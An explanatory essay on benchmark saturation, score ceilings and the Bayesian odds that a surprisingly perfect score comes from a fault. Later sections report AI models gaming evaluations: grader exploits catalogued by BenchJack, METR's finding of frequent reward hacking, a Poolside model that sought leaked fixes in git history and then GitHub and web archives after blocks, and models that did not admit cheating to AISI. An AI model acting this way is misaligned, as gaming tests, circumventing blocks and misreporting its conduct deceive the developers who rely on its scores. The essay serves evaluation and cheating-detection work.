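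Suppose a player easily beats the baseline on the first four of five levels and needs 25 percent more actions than the baseline on the last. The player scores 88 percent for the game under the old limit and 98 percent under the new one. The foundation's paper is inconsistent about the new limit. The text puts the maximum for a level at 115 percent, but the printed formula applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 132 percent. This player would score 100 percent under the printed formula.

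According to ARC Prize, a score of 100 percent means that a model did at least as well as the median human baseline on every level of every game. The rules are slightly looser, because a player with maximum scores on the first four levels can use almost 20 percent more actions than the baseline on the fifth and still get 100 percent.

The baseline is the median among people who completed the level, so it leaves out those who got stuck and doesn't represent the average person. In the foundation's results for its 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42 percent) solved the whole game. Its claim that people can solve 100 percent of the games means that at least two people solved each one. Most people would score well below 100.

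Frontier models scored 0.5 percent or less when ARC-AGI-3 launched. GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7 percent with one scaffold and 99.9 percent with another. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, explains how the two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses, led to different scores. The Standard harness, which produced the lower score, is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness, which produced the higher score, uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

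| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of reasoning effort changes the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness, but by at most 3.2 points with the Provider Adapter. With the Provider Adapter, "high" scores 1.3 points above "maximum", which is weak evidence that it is the better setting. The semi-private set used for these runs has 55 games, each worth 1.8 points, so the gap is less than the value of one game.

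Both results are valid. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures what Astra can do with the tools its developer built for it. Mixing the two in one comparison causes confusion. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many accounts, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The earlier model had used the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 percent. That is still a very large improvement, but about 40 percent of the advertised gap came from the change of harness.

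The limit also hides how far Astra exceeds the baseline. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. A successor that halved the number of actions again could gain at most 1.4 points. In a forum comment, *momom2's Shortform*, momom2 objects that the scoring makes it impossible to measure superhuman play and in practice comes close to testing only whether a model matches the best human. The first objection is correct about the score, but the foundation's action counts show how far a model exceeds the baseline. The second fits the evidence less well, since Astra's scores with the Standard harness range from 17.5 to 62.7 percent. ARC Prize did find something similar within individual games, where a model that has worked out the rules usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

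Scores are also cut off at the bottom, because the foundation saves money by stopping a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. A model that would have finished with more actions gets zero instead of a score below 4 percent. This distortion is much smaller than the one at the top.

### When a model passes every test

A perfect raw score gives an upper bound on how often the model fails. If the model fails a share f of attempts, its chance of passing 200 in a row is (1 − f)^200. This chance falls to 5 percent when f is 1.49 percent, so a developer who sees 200 passes can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 1.5 percent. Lowering that bound to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 consecutive passes.

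Running the same 200 tests ten times, again without a failure, lowers the upper bound on the failure rate to 0.15 percent, but only for those 200 tests. For other tests of the same kind, the bound stays near 1.5 percent, assuming the 200 are an independent random sample of such tests.

A perfect score suggests a minimum for a checkpoint's ability but not a maximum. Suppose there are 200 tests, each with a slope of 1, and the baseline has an even chance of passing each one. A checkpoint with a perfect score is probably at least 4.2 logits better than the baseline. A checkpoint that is 5 logits better passes all 200 tests in about 26 percent of runs, and one that is 8 logits better does so in about 94 percent. If each has one perfect run, their scores don't show which is better.

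The same problem can make a useful change look useless. *SimGuide* (Shah, 2026) tested whether AI agents plan better for a user when each stated preference comes with an example of a past decision. For each of 47 planning tasks, a language model scored from 0 to 1 how well the plan respected the user's preferences. The examples raised the average score by 0.094 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.029 for GPT-4o and only 0.002 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which already had perfect scores on 35 tasks.

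The results don't show that a strong model can do without the examples, because the benchmark could hardly have detected a benefit from them. The strongest model averaged 0.954 without the examples, so it could gain at most 0.046, and the smallest effect that any of the study's comparisons could reliably detect was 0.047. Shah therefore describes effects below the detection threshold as unresolved rather than absent.

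Ceilings also occur on scales with no obvious maximum. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks available, the curve crosses 50 percent beyond the data, at a point that depends mainly on the curve's assumed shape. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Two models with true horizons of 20 and 60 hours might complete nearly the same tasks, so it is better to read a result in this range as "at least 16 hours". METR needs longer tasks to measure such models.

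### Measuring saturation

A suite can saturate before any model passes every test. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart and are approaching the highest score that seems attainable. If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated. Their example of stagnation is LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark on which the top five models score about 79 percent and differ by only 1.1 points. Better models might still get distinguishable scores on it.

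This definition does not depend on human performance. If models outscore people but their scores still differ clearly from one another, the benchmark remains useful for comparing them.

Akhtar and her co-authors measure closeness with an index based on the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE, where SE = sqrt((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/n^α)

index = exp(−R²)

Here n is the number of questions. The exponent α controls how much a large benchmark benefits from its size, and the researchers set it to 0.5. An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with chance variation. The researchers call an index of at least 0.7 high saturation and an index of at least 0.9 very high.

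The index measures only the first condition. If the top five models pass between 45 and 55 percent of the suite's 200 tests, the index is 0.75, which counts as high saturation, even though none of the models is near the ceiling.

Much of this result comes from the exponent, α. In the usual formula for the standard error, α is 1, so 200 independent tests count as 200. With α at 0.5, they count as about 14. The usual formula would give the same five models an index of 0.02. The next table repeats the calculation for five benchmarks whose scores the researchers give in detail.

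| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | Index, α = 0 | Index, α = 0.5 | Index, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.0002 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.98 | 0.55 | Below 0.0001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.97 | 0.22 | Below 0.0001 |

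The benchmarks are in the same order in every column, but their labels change. All five have very high saturation when α is 0, and only LiveBench still has high saturation when α is 1. When the researchers changed α from 0.5 to 1 for all 60 of their benchmarks, the ranking also stayed largely intact, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3 percent of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands. They report that most changes are between neighbouring bands, but in the table MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench each move three bands.

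The researchers chose α = 0.5 because benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise never count as saturated. That is sensible for a broad survey, and similar questions do provide less information than their number suggests. But for a developer comparing checkpoints on one suite, the usual formula is a better starting point, with an adjustment if tests share a source. On Humanity's Last Exam, α = 0.5 gives a standard error of 9.3 points for the difference between two models, while the usual formula gives 1.3 points. With the larger standard error, even the 11.4 points between first and fifth place would be too small to count under the researchers' criterion of 1.96 standard errors.

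The main finding, that 29 of the 60 benchmarks have high or very high saturation, therefore depends heavily on α. The comparisons between types of benchmark are less sensitive to α because they depend mostly on the ranking. The researchers took most of the benchmarks from 61 reports by major AI developers, keeping those that appeared in at least five. They then recorded properties of each benchmark that people expected to speed up or delay saturation.

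| Property | What they found |
|---|---|
| Age | 42.9 percent of benchmarks under two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5 percent of those over five years old |
| Number of questions | Larger benchmarks were less saturated |
| Who wrote the questions | Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age |
| Public or private questions | No meaningful difference |
| Multiple choice or free answers | No meaningful difference |
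| Questions built from templates | No significant difference |
| English only or several languages | English-only benchmarks were more saturated, but also older |
| Number of citations | No significant link after allowing for age |

An effect of age is plausible, since developers have had longer to improve their models on older benchmarks, but it isn't statistically significant in the simple comparison. In a joint analysis of all the properties, age and size were the most consistent predictors. The effect of size is partly built into the index, because when α is 0.5, a benchmark with more questions gets a lower index for the same gap between models. A fairer test would repeat the analysis with α at 0, where size has no direct effect on the index.

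Only four of the 60 benchmarks kept their questions private, which is far too few to show that secrecy doesn't help. The result does show that benchmarks with private questions can still saturate. Free-answer questions provide more information than multiple-choice ones, but a comparison of 31 benchmarks of one kind with 28 of the other gives no sign that free-answer questions delay saturation.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers set rules in advance for when to revise or retire a benchmark. For a private suite, a simple rule would be to start writing harder tests when a checkpoint passes about 85 percent, where each test gives roughly half its maximum information. A developer who waits until several checkpoints are indistinguishable at the top will already have been working with poor measurements for a while.

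### Noise ceilings

Broken tests can cap scores below 100 percent. If six of the 200 tests reject every correct solution, a flawless checkpoint scores 97 percent. A developer who doesn't know about the six will see scores level off at 97 percent and may spend months trying to train away failures caused by the tests.

Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of 500 bug reports, as an example of a plateau that comes from the evaluation and not from the models. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent of them, or 82 tasks, had unit tests that rejected working repairs. Those 82 tasks make up 16.4 percent of the benchmark. If all of them rejected a model's repairs, a model that repaired every bug would score 83.6 percent, only slightly higher than the best models, which already scored above 80 percent.

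That figure is only a rough noise ceiling. The real ceiling could be higher, because a faulty unit test may still accept some correct repairs. For instance, a model may happen to choose the function name that a test requires. The ceiling could also be lower, because the audit covered only tasks that models often failed. The audit also raised the concern that scores increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the projects during training. A model that remembers the original repair may pass a unit test that rejects other correct repairs, and so could score above the noise ceiling for honest work.

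Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath in June 2026 to deal with faulty problems. The fourth and hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50. The best score on that tier was about 5 percent in July 2025 and 97.6 percent in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra took the corrected version.

These two scores are from different versions, so the corrections could explain part of the increase, but probably not a large part. A score of 5 percent on 50 problems means two or three correct answers, and even if all were among the remaining 43, the score on those would have been at most 7 percent. This conclusion would change only if many correct answers had been wrongly marked as failures. At 97.6 percent, Astra was about one problem short of a perfect score. Scores on this tier can now show that a later model is roughly as good, but not how much better it is.

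Some tests have a ceiling below 100 percent even though nobody made a mistake in the answer key. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, starts from the fact that a model sees only the prompt, while the right answer may depend on information the prompt leaves out. He defines a task's reliability ceiling as

R* = I(X; Y)/H(Y)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right answer Y before anyone sees the prompt, and I(X; Y) is the part of it that the prompt X removes. If the prompt settles the answer completely, as in arithmetic, R* is 1. If it doesn't, no increase in the model's size or training data can bring R* up to 1, because the missing information isn't in the input.

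Majumdar divides the missing part in two. Some of it exists and could be added to the prompt, such as the date format a grader expects. The rest has no fixed value, such as which of two poems is better. In a pass-or-fail suite, the first kind is common and easy to fix. If a test asks for a date without specifying a format and the grader accepts only one of two equally likely formats, even a perfect model passes half the time. That test has a slope of zero, like one whose grader passes attempts at random.

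As an illustration, he applied the index of Akhtar and colleagues to four kinds of benchmarks. The saturated mathematics benchmarks had nearly perfect top scores. Most of the writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, yet all but one of these were highly saturated. This fits his theory, but clustering at a low score may also mean that current models share weaknesses. In his theory, the ceiling is a property of the task, so a plateau among today's models can only suggest where it might be.

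### Using transcripts after scores have saturated

Two checkpoints that pass the same tests may still differ in how they passed, for example in the number of actions they took, which ARC-AGI-3 counts. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines whether the full transcript of a solved task, including the model's reasoning and tool use, can be used to predict how the model will do on harder tasks.

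The researchers simulated saturation with results from existing benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. They grouped models by half-year of release and used each group to predict the next.

1. They took the three most capable models in the older group and labelled a task as saturated if all three solved it.
2. They fitted item response theory to the remaining, harder tasks to measure the ability of every model, old and new.
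3. They gave each prediction method the abilities of the older models and transcripts of correctly solved saturated tasks from both groups.
4. They compared the predicted abilities of the newer models with the measured ones.

Because the methods received only correct solutions, they couldn't use the pass rate. The most successful was pairwise judging, in which a language model judges which of two transcripts shows more ability. Across 16 newer models, its average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the older group.

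The improvement is real but smaller than it sounds. In units of ability, the typical error fell from about 1.17 to 0.51, a factor of 2.3. The baseline is also easy to beat, because new models are usually better than the average of the previous half-year. A forecast that allowed for the usual rate of progress would have been a harder baseline.

| Field | Squared error, older group's average | Squared error, pairwise judging |
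|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |

Pairwise judging was significantly better than the baseline method only in coding and cybersecurity, where models act over many steps. The three other methods, which used measurable features (such as length), a numerical representation of the text, or a score for each transcript on its own, were not significantly better than the baseline method when the researchers pooled the four fields.

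The researchers removed one part of the transcript at a time to find out which parts matter. Without the model's reasoning, the error rose from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding and from 0.20 to 0.75 in cybersecurity. Removing the record of tool use raised it to 0.79 in cybersecurity but made no difference in coding. Companies often withhold their models' reasoning, which could limit the method. But in coding, with reasoning hidden for every model, the method still beat the baseline method on all six closed models the researchers tried.

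Pairwise judging failed badly on the first models trained to reason at length before answering. These models appeared in early 2025 and were much better at mathematics than earlier ones. The method had been calibrated on models from late 2024, and it underestimated the five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units of ability. Its squared error was 6.20 for them, compared with 0.24 for three models of the older type. Hiding the reasoning text reduced the error only to 3.37, so the length of the new transcripts explained only part of the error.

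A developer will probably face the same difficulty, because a change in training method can alter how a checkpoint works as well as how much it can do. Pairwise judging is most useful for comparing checkpoints from similar training runs. After a change of method, even a few dozen harder tests would be a safer guide, and the developer can also use the results to check whether the transcript predictions still hold.

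## When a perfect score is evidence that something is wrong

A checkpoint that passes all 200 tests may be able to do all 200 tasks. Whether a developer should believe this depends mostly on earlier scores. After checkpoints that passed 190, 194 and 197 tests, a score of 200 is not surprising. If the baseline passed 100 tests and the next checkpoint passes 200, a fault in the evaluation may be the more likely explanation.

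### Explanations of a perfect score

| Explanation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Real ability | The checkpoint can do every task as intended |
| Tests that have become too easy | Models improved until even ordinary checkpoints passed nearly everything |
| Contamination | The training data contained the tasks or their answers |
| Grader exploitation | The model got passes by acting on the scoring process |
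| A grader that passes everything | The grader returns a pass whatever the model does, for instance after a crash |
| A reporting error | The tests ran properly, but the published number is wrong |
| The best of many runs | Someone ran the suite repeatedly and reported only the highest score |

Some of these explanations are hard to reconcile with a baseline score of 50 on the same suite. A grader that passes everything would have given the baseline 100 too, unless somebody changed the grader between the two runs or only the new checkpoint's output crashes it. Contamination can explain the jump only if the new checkpoint was trained on test answers that the baseline wasn't.

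Picking the best of many whole runs raises a score modestly. For a model with a true pass rate of 98.5 percent, the best of 20 runs is perfect 63 percent of the time. Picking the best attempt at each test raises the score much more. A model with an even chance of passing each test gets a perfect score 82 percent of the time if the developer counts a test as passed when any of ten attempts succeeds.

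A perfect score reported for GPT-4 involved this kind of selection, along with other faults. *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Florin and colleagues, 2023) reported the score on 288 questions from mathematics and computing courses at MIT. GPT-4 first answered each question without any examples, then graded its own answers against the official solutions. If an answer didn't get full marks, GPT-4 tried the question again with three similar questions and their solutions added to the prompt, and then with other methods, such as criticizing its own answer. The paper describes passing questions from one method to the next "until achieving a perfect score". The researchers therefore used the answer key to decide which questions the model could retry, an advantage no student has in an exam.

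Three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, reran the first step and began grading the answers by hand, with help from outside experts. Of the first 96 questions, GPT-4 had answered about 58 percent correctly and 32 percent incorrectly, and the rest were invalid or mostly correct. These provisional results are far below 100 percent. According to Wccftech's *No, ChatGPT-4 Can't Get an MIT Degree* (2023), the students also found that some of the example questions in the prompts gave away the solutions.

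Analytics India Magazine's *The Rise of Lame LLM Papers* also raises the concern that GPT-4 was grading its own answers. Retries make a lenient grader more harmful because each new answer gives it another chance to accept a wrong one. If a grader accepts 20 percent of wrong answers, a model that cannot answer a question still has a 67 percent chance of being marked correct at least once in five attempts.

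### The probability of a fault

Bayes' rule shows how far a high score should raise the suspicion of a fault. Let f be the share of runs with a fault that can inflate the score, q the chance that such a fault produces a score of at least 99 percent, and r the chance that an honest checkpoint scores that high. After a score of 99 percent or more, the probability of a fault is

P(fault) = fq/(fq + (1 − f)r)

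Suppose that 2 percent of runs have a fault, that 30 percent of faulty runs score 99 percent or higher, and that the next checkpoint scores that high in 1 of every 1,000 runs without a fault. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Out of 100,000 runs, 2,000 would have a fault, and 600 of those would score 99 percent or higher. Of the 98,000 runs without a fault, 98 would score that high. Faulty runs would therefore account for 600 of the 698 high scores, or about 86 percent.

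Now suppose the model was already strong and half of fault-free runs would reach 99 percent. Faults still produce 600 high scores, but fault-free runs produce 49,000, so the probability that the same score comes from a fault is about 1 percent.

| Chance that an honest checkpoint scores 99 percent or more | Probability of a fault, if 0.5% of runs have one | If 2% do | If 10% do |
|---|---|---|---|
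| 1 in 1,000 | 60% | 86% | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 13% | 38% | 77% |
| 1 in 10 | 1.5% | 6% | 25% |
| 1 in 2 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 6% |

The result depends heavily on r, which depends on the size of the jump. If a checkpoint has the same chance of passing each of the 200 tests, it needs a true pass rate of about 98.7 percent to get at least 198 passes half the time. That is 4.3 logits above a baseline at 50 percent. A checkpoint that had gained only 0.4 logits would practically never get 198 passes by luck, so the one in 1,000 must be the chance that training really produced an enormous gain. But if the previous checkpoint had a true pass rate of 97 percent, a gain of 0.4 logits would give the next one a 23 percent chance of at least 198 passes. If 2 percent of runs have a fault, the probability of a fault in this case would be about 3 percent.

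A developer can't establish a figure like one in 1,000 from past results alone. If none of 30 earlier checkpoints made such a jump, the developer can be 95 percent confident only that the true chance is below about 10 percent. To justify a lower figure, the developer has to judge how quickly training can improve a model. If typical gains have been around 0.4 logits and the largest was 1, a gain of 4.3 is well outside that range, but a new training method could make past gains a poor guide.

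Large jumps that stop short of 100 percent are also suspicious. Suppose that another 20 percent of faults produce scores from 85 to just under 99 percent, and that one in 500 checkpoints without a fault jumps from 50 percent into that range. The probability of a fault after a jump to 90 percent would then be 67 percent. A developer who investigates only perfect scores would miss these faults.

### How completely a fault can inflate a score

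A test by a group at the University of California, Berkeley, supports the assumption that faults often produce scores near 100 percent. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the group ran a program built to exploit the scoring of eight benchmarks for AI agents. The program got 100 percent on five of them and roughly 100 percent on a sixth without solving any tasks. It got about 98 percent on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 73 percent on OSWorld.

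A month later the group published a larger audit of ten benchmarks, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). It describes BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to look for faults in a benchmark and then build an exploit. The exploits could use only information and actions available to a model in an official run. They reached nearly perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks, again without solving a task. OSWorld was one of the nine, so the earlier 73 percent had understated how far exploits could raise its score. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks differ so much that the exploit worked fully on only one part of it.

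BenchJack reported 219 separate flaws, which the researchers sort into eight kinds.

| Kind of fault | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The model and the grader share an environment that the model can change |
| Reachable answers | The model can get at the reference solutions while it works |
| Unsafe execution | The grader runs code or other input that comes from the model |
| Judge manipulation | Text in an answer can sway a language model that grades it |
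| Weak text matching | The grader rewards expected words instead of a correct answer |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The grader checks something easier than the task |
| Misplaced trust | The grader relies on results that the model could have altered |
| Excessive permissions | The model has access that the task doesn't require |

Most of the flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. In a suite of 200 tests, a flaw in one test can affect only half a point of the score, while a flaw in the shared grading system can affect all 100 points. The exploits relied mainly on shared flaws, most often poor isolation and misplaced trust, which is why they can raise a score to 100 instead of adding a few points.

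Some benchmarks were much easier to repair than others. A first round of patches stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones when it searched again. After that round, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks, which had safer designs that better separated the grader from the model. Three rounds of patching brought that share below 10 percent on all four, and to zero on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable after the first round. Wang and colleagues attribute such weaknesses to design choices that patching the code can't undo.

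The audit shows how high a deliberate exploit can push scores, which supports a high value of q for faults in a shared grader. It doesn't show how often a model that is trying to do the tasks would exploit such faults, though Wang and colleagues cite METR's finding that two models from 2025 did so in more than 30 percent of its runs. Contamination and reporting errors may also inflate scores less than grader faults do, so the figure of 30 percent for all faults together is still a guess.

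### Tests with wrong answers

A perfect score is most suspicious when the answer key contains errors, because a model that answered every question correctly would score below 100 percent. The obvious explanation is that the model saw the key and repeated its errors, although a broken grader or a reporting error could also produce a perfect score.

Suppose six of the 200 answer keys are wrong, so a flawless model should score 97 percent. To reach 99 percent, it has to match at least four of the six wrong keys. If it has an independent 5 percent chance of matching each one, this happens about once in 11,600 runs. Using the earlier figures of a 2 percent chance of a fault and a 30 percent chance of reaching 99 percent if there is one, the probability of a fault given that score is about 99 percent. Without the wrong keys, the same score from a strong model implied a probability of about 1 percent.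 The argument therefore applies even to a model that everyone expects to do well.

Wccftech argues that the perfect score on the MIT questions was itself suspicious. The students found ten questions that could not be solved, for example because necessary information was missing. If all ten were among the 288 test questions, a legitimate score could not have exceeded 96.5 percent unless the model guessed some of the official answers. The perfect score pointed to leaked solutions or bad grading, and there was evidence of leaks.

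The same reasoning came up in 2024 over Reflection 70B, an open model whose developer claimed 99.2 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DailyAI's *Is Reflection 70B the most powerful open-source LLM or a scam?* explains that some of the official answers are wrong, and concludes that a model could exceed 99 percent only by repeating the errors. This follows only if at least 1 percent of the official answers are wrong. If fewer are, a model that solved every problem correctly would still score above 99 percent.

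VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) describes an investigation by Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied the training data. He found a bug in how the evaluation code handled responses from an outside service, and corrected the GSM8K score to 95.2 percent. He also reported no significant overlap between the training data and the benchmarks. Some outsiders remained unconvinced, partly because more of the scores had changed than he acknowledged. If his account is right, the wrong-key argument was right that there was a problem but wrong about its cause. The bug had also inflated the score on MATH, a harder benchmark, from 70.8 to 79.7 percent. Although this error was more than twice as large as the one on GSM8K, the score didn't look impossible.

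The argument is weaker if the disputed tasks are ambiguous, with both the official answer and the supposedly correct one being reasonable. An honest model might then give the official answer half the time. It would match at least four of the six official answers 34 percent of the time, and the probability of a fault would fall from 99 to about 2 percent. The argument also fails when a grader accepts several answers, because a model can pass with the right one.

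Models can also make the same mistakes as people. If the writer of an answer key overlooked a condition that is easy to miss, a model may overlook it too, so its chance of matching the incorrect key is well above 5 percent. The best evidence that a model had access to the answers is a match with an official answer that no plausible reasoning produces, such as a number with a typo. Three or four such matches are hard to explain any other way.

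### Cheating detection in chess

Chess officials face a similar problem when a player does much better than expected. A cheater can get moves from a chess engine, a program stronger than any human player, so investigators compare the player's moves with the engine's. The best-known expert is Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist whom the International Chess Federation pays to monitor tournaments, according to TIME.

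Regan's screening test uses a scale much like the standard scores for checkpoints. A player who performs as expected for their rating scores 50, and the standard deviation is 5 (Regan, 2025, *Prof. Regan’s statistical system explained*). The number of heads in 100 coin tosses has the same mean and standard deviation. Tournaments produce nearly 100,000 player results a year, so even rare scores will turn up among honest players. The table shows how many to expect, based on the probabilities in *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (Regan, 2022).

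| Screening score | Standard deviations above expectation | Chance for an honest player | Expected honest cases in 100,000 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 3 | 1 in 741 | 135 |
| 70 | 4 | 1 in 31,574 | 3 |
| 75 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.03 |

In 2023, Regan's screening gave a score of 75 to a low-rated player who won only 4 points out of 9. Regan cites this as an example of a natural outlier. According to the table, a 75 from an honest player should appear only about once in 35 years. If this player was honest, extreme screening scores must be more common than the bell curve implies. Regan uses the screening score only to decide which cases need a closer look.

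The full test allows for the difficulty of the positions the player faced. Its most common result is an innocent explanation, that more of the moves than usual were forced or obvious. ChessBase's *Is Hans Niemann cheating?* describes how Regan dealt with an accusation against the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Kramnik's moves had matched an engine's at a very high rate, but the rate was normal once Regan excluded the forced moves. Forced moves raise the match rate without showing anything unusual about the player, just as tests that every recent checkpoint passes raise a checkpoint's score without showing anything unusual about that checkpoint.

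Even after the full test, the meaning of a result depends on how common cheating is. Regan estimates that about one player in 5,000 cheats in person and one in 50 online. Suppose every cheater would score four standard deviations above expectation. Among 5,000 players in person, there would be one cheater and 0.16 false alarms on average, so a player with that score would have about an 86 percent chance of being a cheater. Among 30,000 players online, there would be 600 cheaters and about one false alarm, so the same score would be nearly conclusive.

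Regan prefers a standard of 99.5 percent certainty, or one wrong decision in 200. For in-person play, meeting that standard takes a result of about five standard deviations if there is no other evidence. When there is other evidence, he treats 2.5 standard deviations as the minimum for a result to carry much weight.

Not all cheaters produce extreme results, which lowers these odds. If only one in ten does, Bayes' rule gives online odds of about 60 to 1 instead of 600 to 1. Regan argues that the odds stay at 600 to 1 because a less sensitive test is also less likely to flag a brilliant honest player. This is true only if the test produces fewer false alarms than its stated probability implies. The same caution applies to q in the checkpoint calculation, which shouldn't assume that every fault leads to a perfect score.

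Developers also make many comparisons. A laboratory that runs 50 checkpoints on 40 suites has 2,000 results, and about two of them will be one-in-1,000 surprises that occur by chance. It would be misleading to pick out one of these afterwards and quote its probability as one in 1,000. Regan warns about a related problem, choosing evidence after the fact. A phone found on a suspected player is relevant, but green sneakers are not, however few players wear them. Similarly, anyone who reads 200 transcripts after a surprising score will probably find something odd, so it helps to decide in advance what would count as evidence of a fault.

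Regan checks his false alarm rate on large numbers of real games. University at Buffalo course notes also describe tests on artificial players, which he creates by randomly combining games from different people. Confirmed cases of in-person cheating are scarce, so he has much less data on how many cheaters the test misses. A developer can create known cases by deliberately introducing faults, such as adding the answers to a model's prompt, and seeing how the scores change.

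### The objection that suspicion denies real progress

A critic of Regan's method argued that it would accuse anyone who plays better than their current rating, including every talented young player who is improving. The concern is reasonable, since honest players can produce extreme results. As a young player, Regan tied for the third-highest rate of moves matching an engine's in the whole series of Lone Pine tournaments, which took place before engines were good enough to help.

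The objection is stronger for AI models, because developers build each new one to outperform the last. Someone who expects little progress will consider any large gain unlikely, and by Bayes' rule will then treat each real gain as evidence of a fault. For example, someone who had thought the rapid rise in FrontierMath scores nearly impossible could have dismissed it as contamination. They could also switch to another explanation each time a check finds nothing.

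A developer can make the suspicion testable by writing down, before the run, the expected range of scores and the result that would dispel it. If the suspected problem is contamination, that result could be a similar score on new questions of the same difficulty. Zhang's *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* describes such a test using GSM1k, a new benchmark written to match GSM8K in how often people solve the problems, how many steps the solutions take and how large the answers are. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8 percent on the new problems, and several families of models did worse across almost all sizes.

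Many of the best models, however, showed little sign of having memorized the old problems, and every model could solve some of the new ones. Suspecting every GSM8K score would therefore have been justified for some models but not for many of the strongest. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K problems word for word tended to have larger drops, which supports partial memorization as the cause, although this likelihood accounted for only about a third of the variation.

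A developer who is worried about bias should question surprisingly low scores as carefully as high ones. Someone who checked only high scores for faults would have accepted Opus 4.5's first result on CORE-Bench, which was less than half its later score.

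## How suspicious scores are checked, and what the checks have found

When a checkpoint scores far higher than expected, the developer can start by rerunning the suite, reading some transcripts and testing the grader. Writing new tests takes longer, but it can reveal contamination, which may not show up in a transcript.

### Repeating the run and reading the transcripts

A second run shows whether the first score was luck. A leak or a broken grader will usually inflate both scores, so somebody also has to read what the model did.

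*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a suspicious score in 2026 at Poolside, a company that builds coding models. One training run of its model Laguna M.1 gained about 20 points over a weekend on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects. The new score of about 64 percent would have put the model first on the leaderboard, ahead of much bigger ones. Luck could hardly explain the gain, since 20 points is about four standard errors even on a suite of 200 tests. The team suspected cheating because the model had made no similar jump on other benchmarks.

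The transcripts confirmed the suspicion. Each task gives the model a software project as it stood before programmers fixed a particular bug, but these copies also contained the project's later history, including the fix. The model had searched that history and found the reference solution. Users had reported this leak the year before, and Poolside found it to varying degrees in three related benchmarks.

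Removing the later history did not end the problem, because the model also looked for solutions on GitHub, where the projects are public. After the team blocked GitHub, the model tried web archives and software package collections. Some of these searches failed. Adams and colleagues found that other companies' agents searched for solutions too.

A fault that explains a large jump is easy to find in transcripts. If copied solutions accounted for the whole 20-point gain, they made up nearly a third of the passes, and a random sample of ten passes would include at least one copy 98 percent of the time. A fault behind 1 percent of passes would appear in a sample of that size about one time in ten. It helps to start with tests the previous checkpoint failed, because most of the suspicious passes will be there.

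The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, uses language models to review transcripts because reading every one by hand is impractical for a large test suite. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that each reviewer receives the transcript, the score, the intended solution and a list of known kinds of cheating, with examples of what to count and what to ignore. The reviewer rates its confidence in each finding from 1 to 10. CAISI averages the ratings of several reviewers and counts cases that average at least 5. People then confirmed each case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

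Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor way to check a suspicious score. The UK's AI Security Institute questioned models about their attempts to cheat on its cyber tests. According to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the models did not consistently admit the attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

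### Scoring an agent that does nothing

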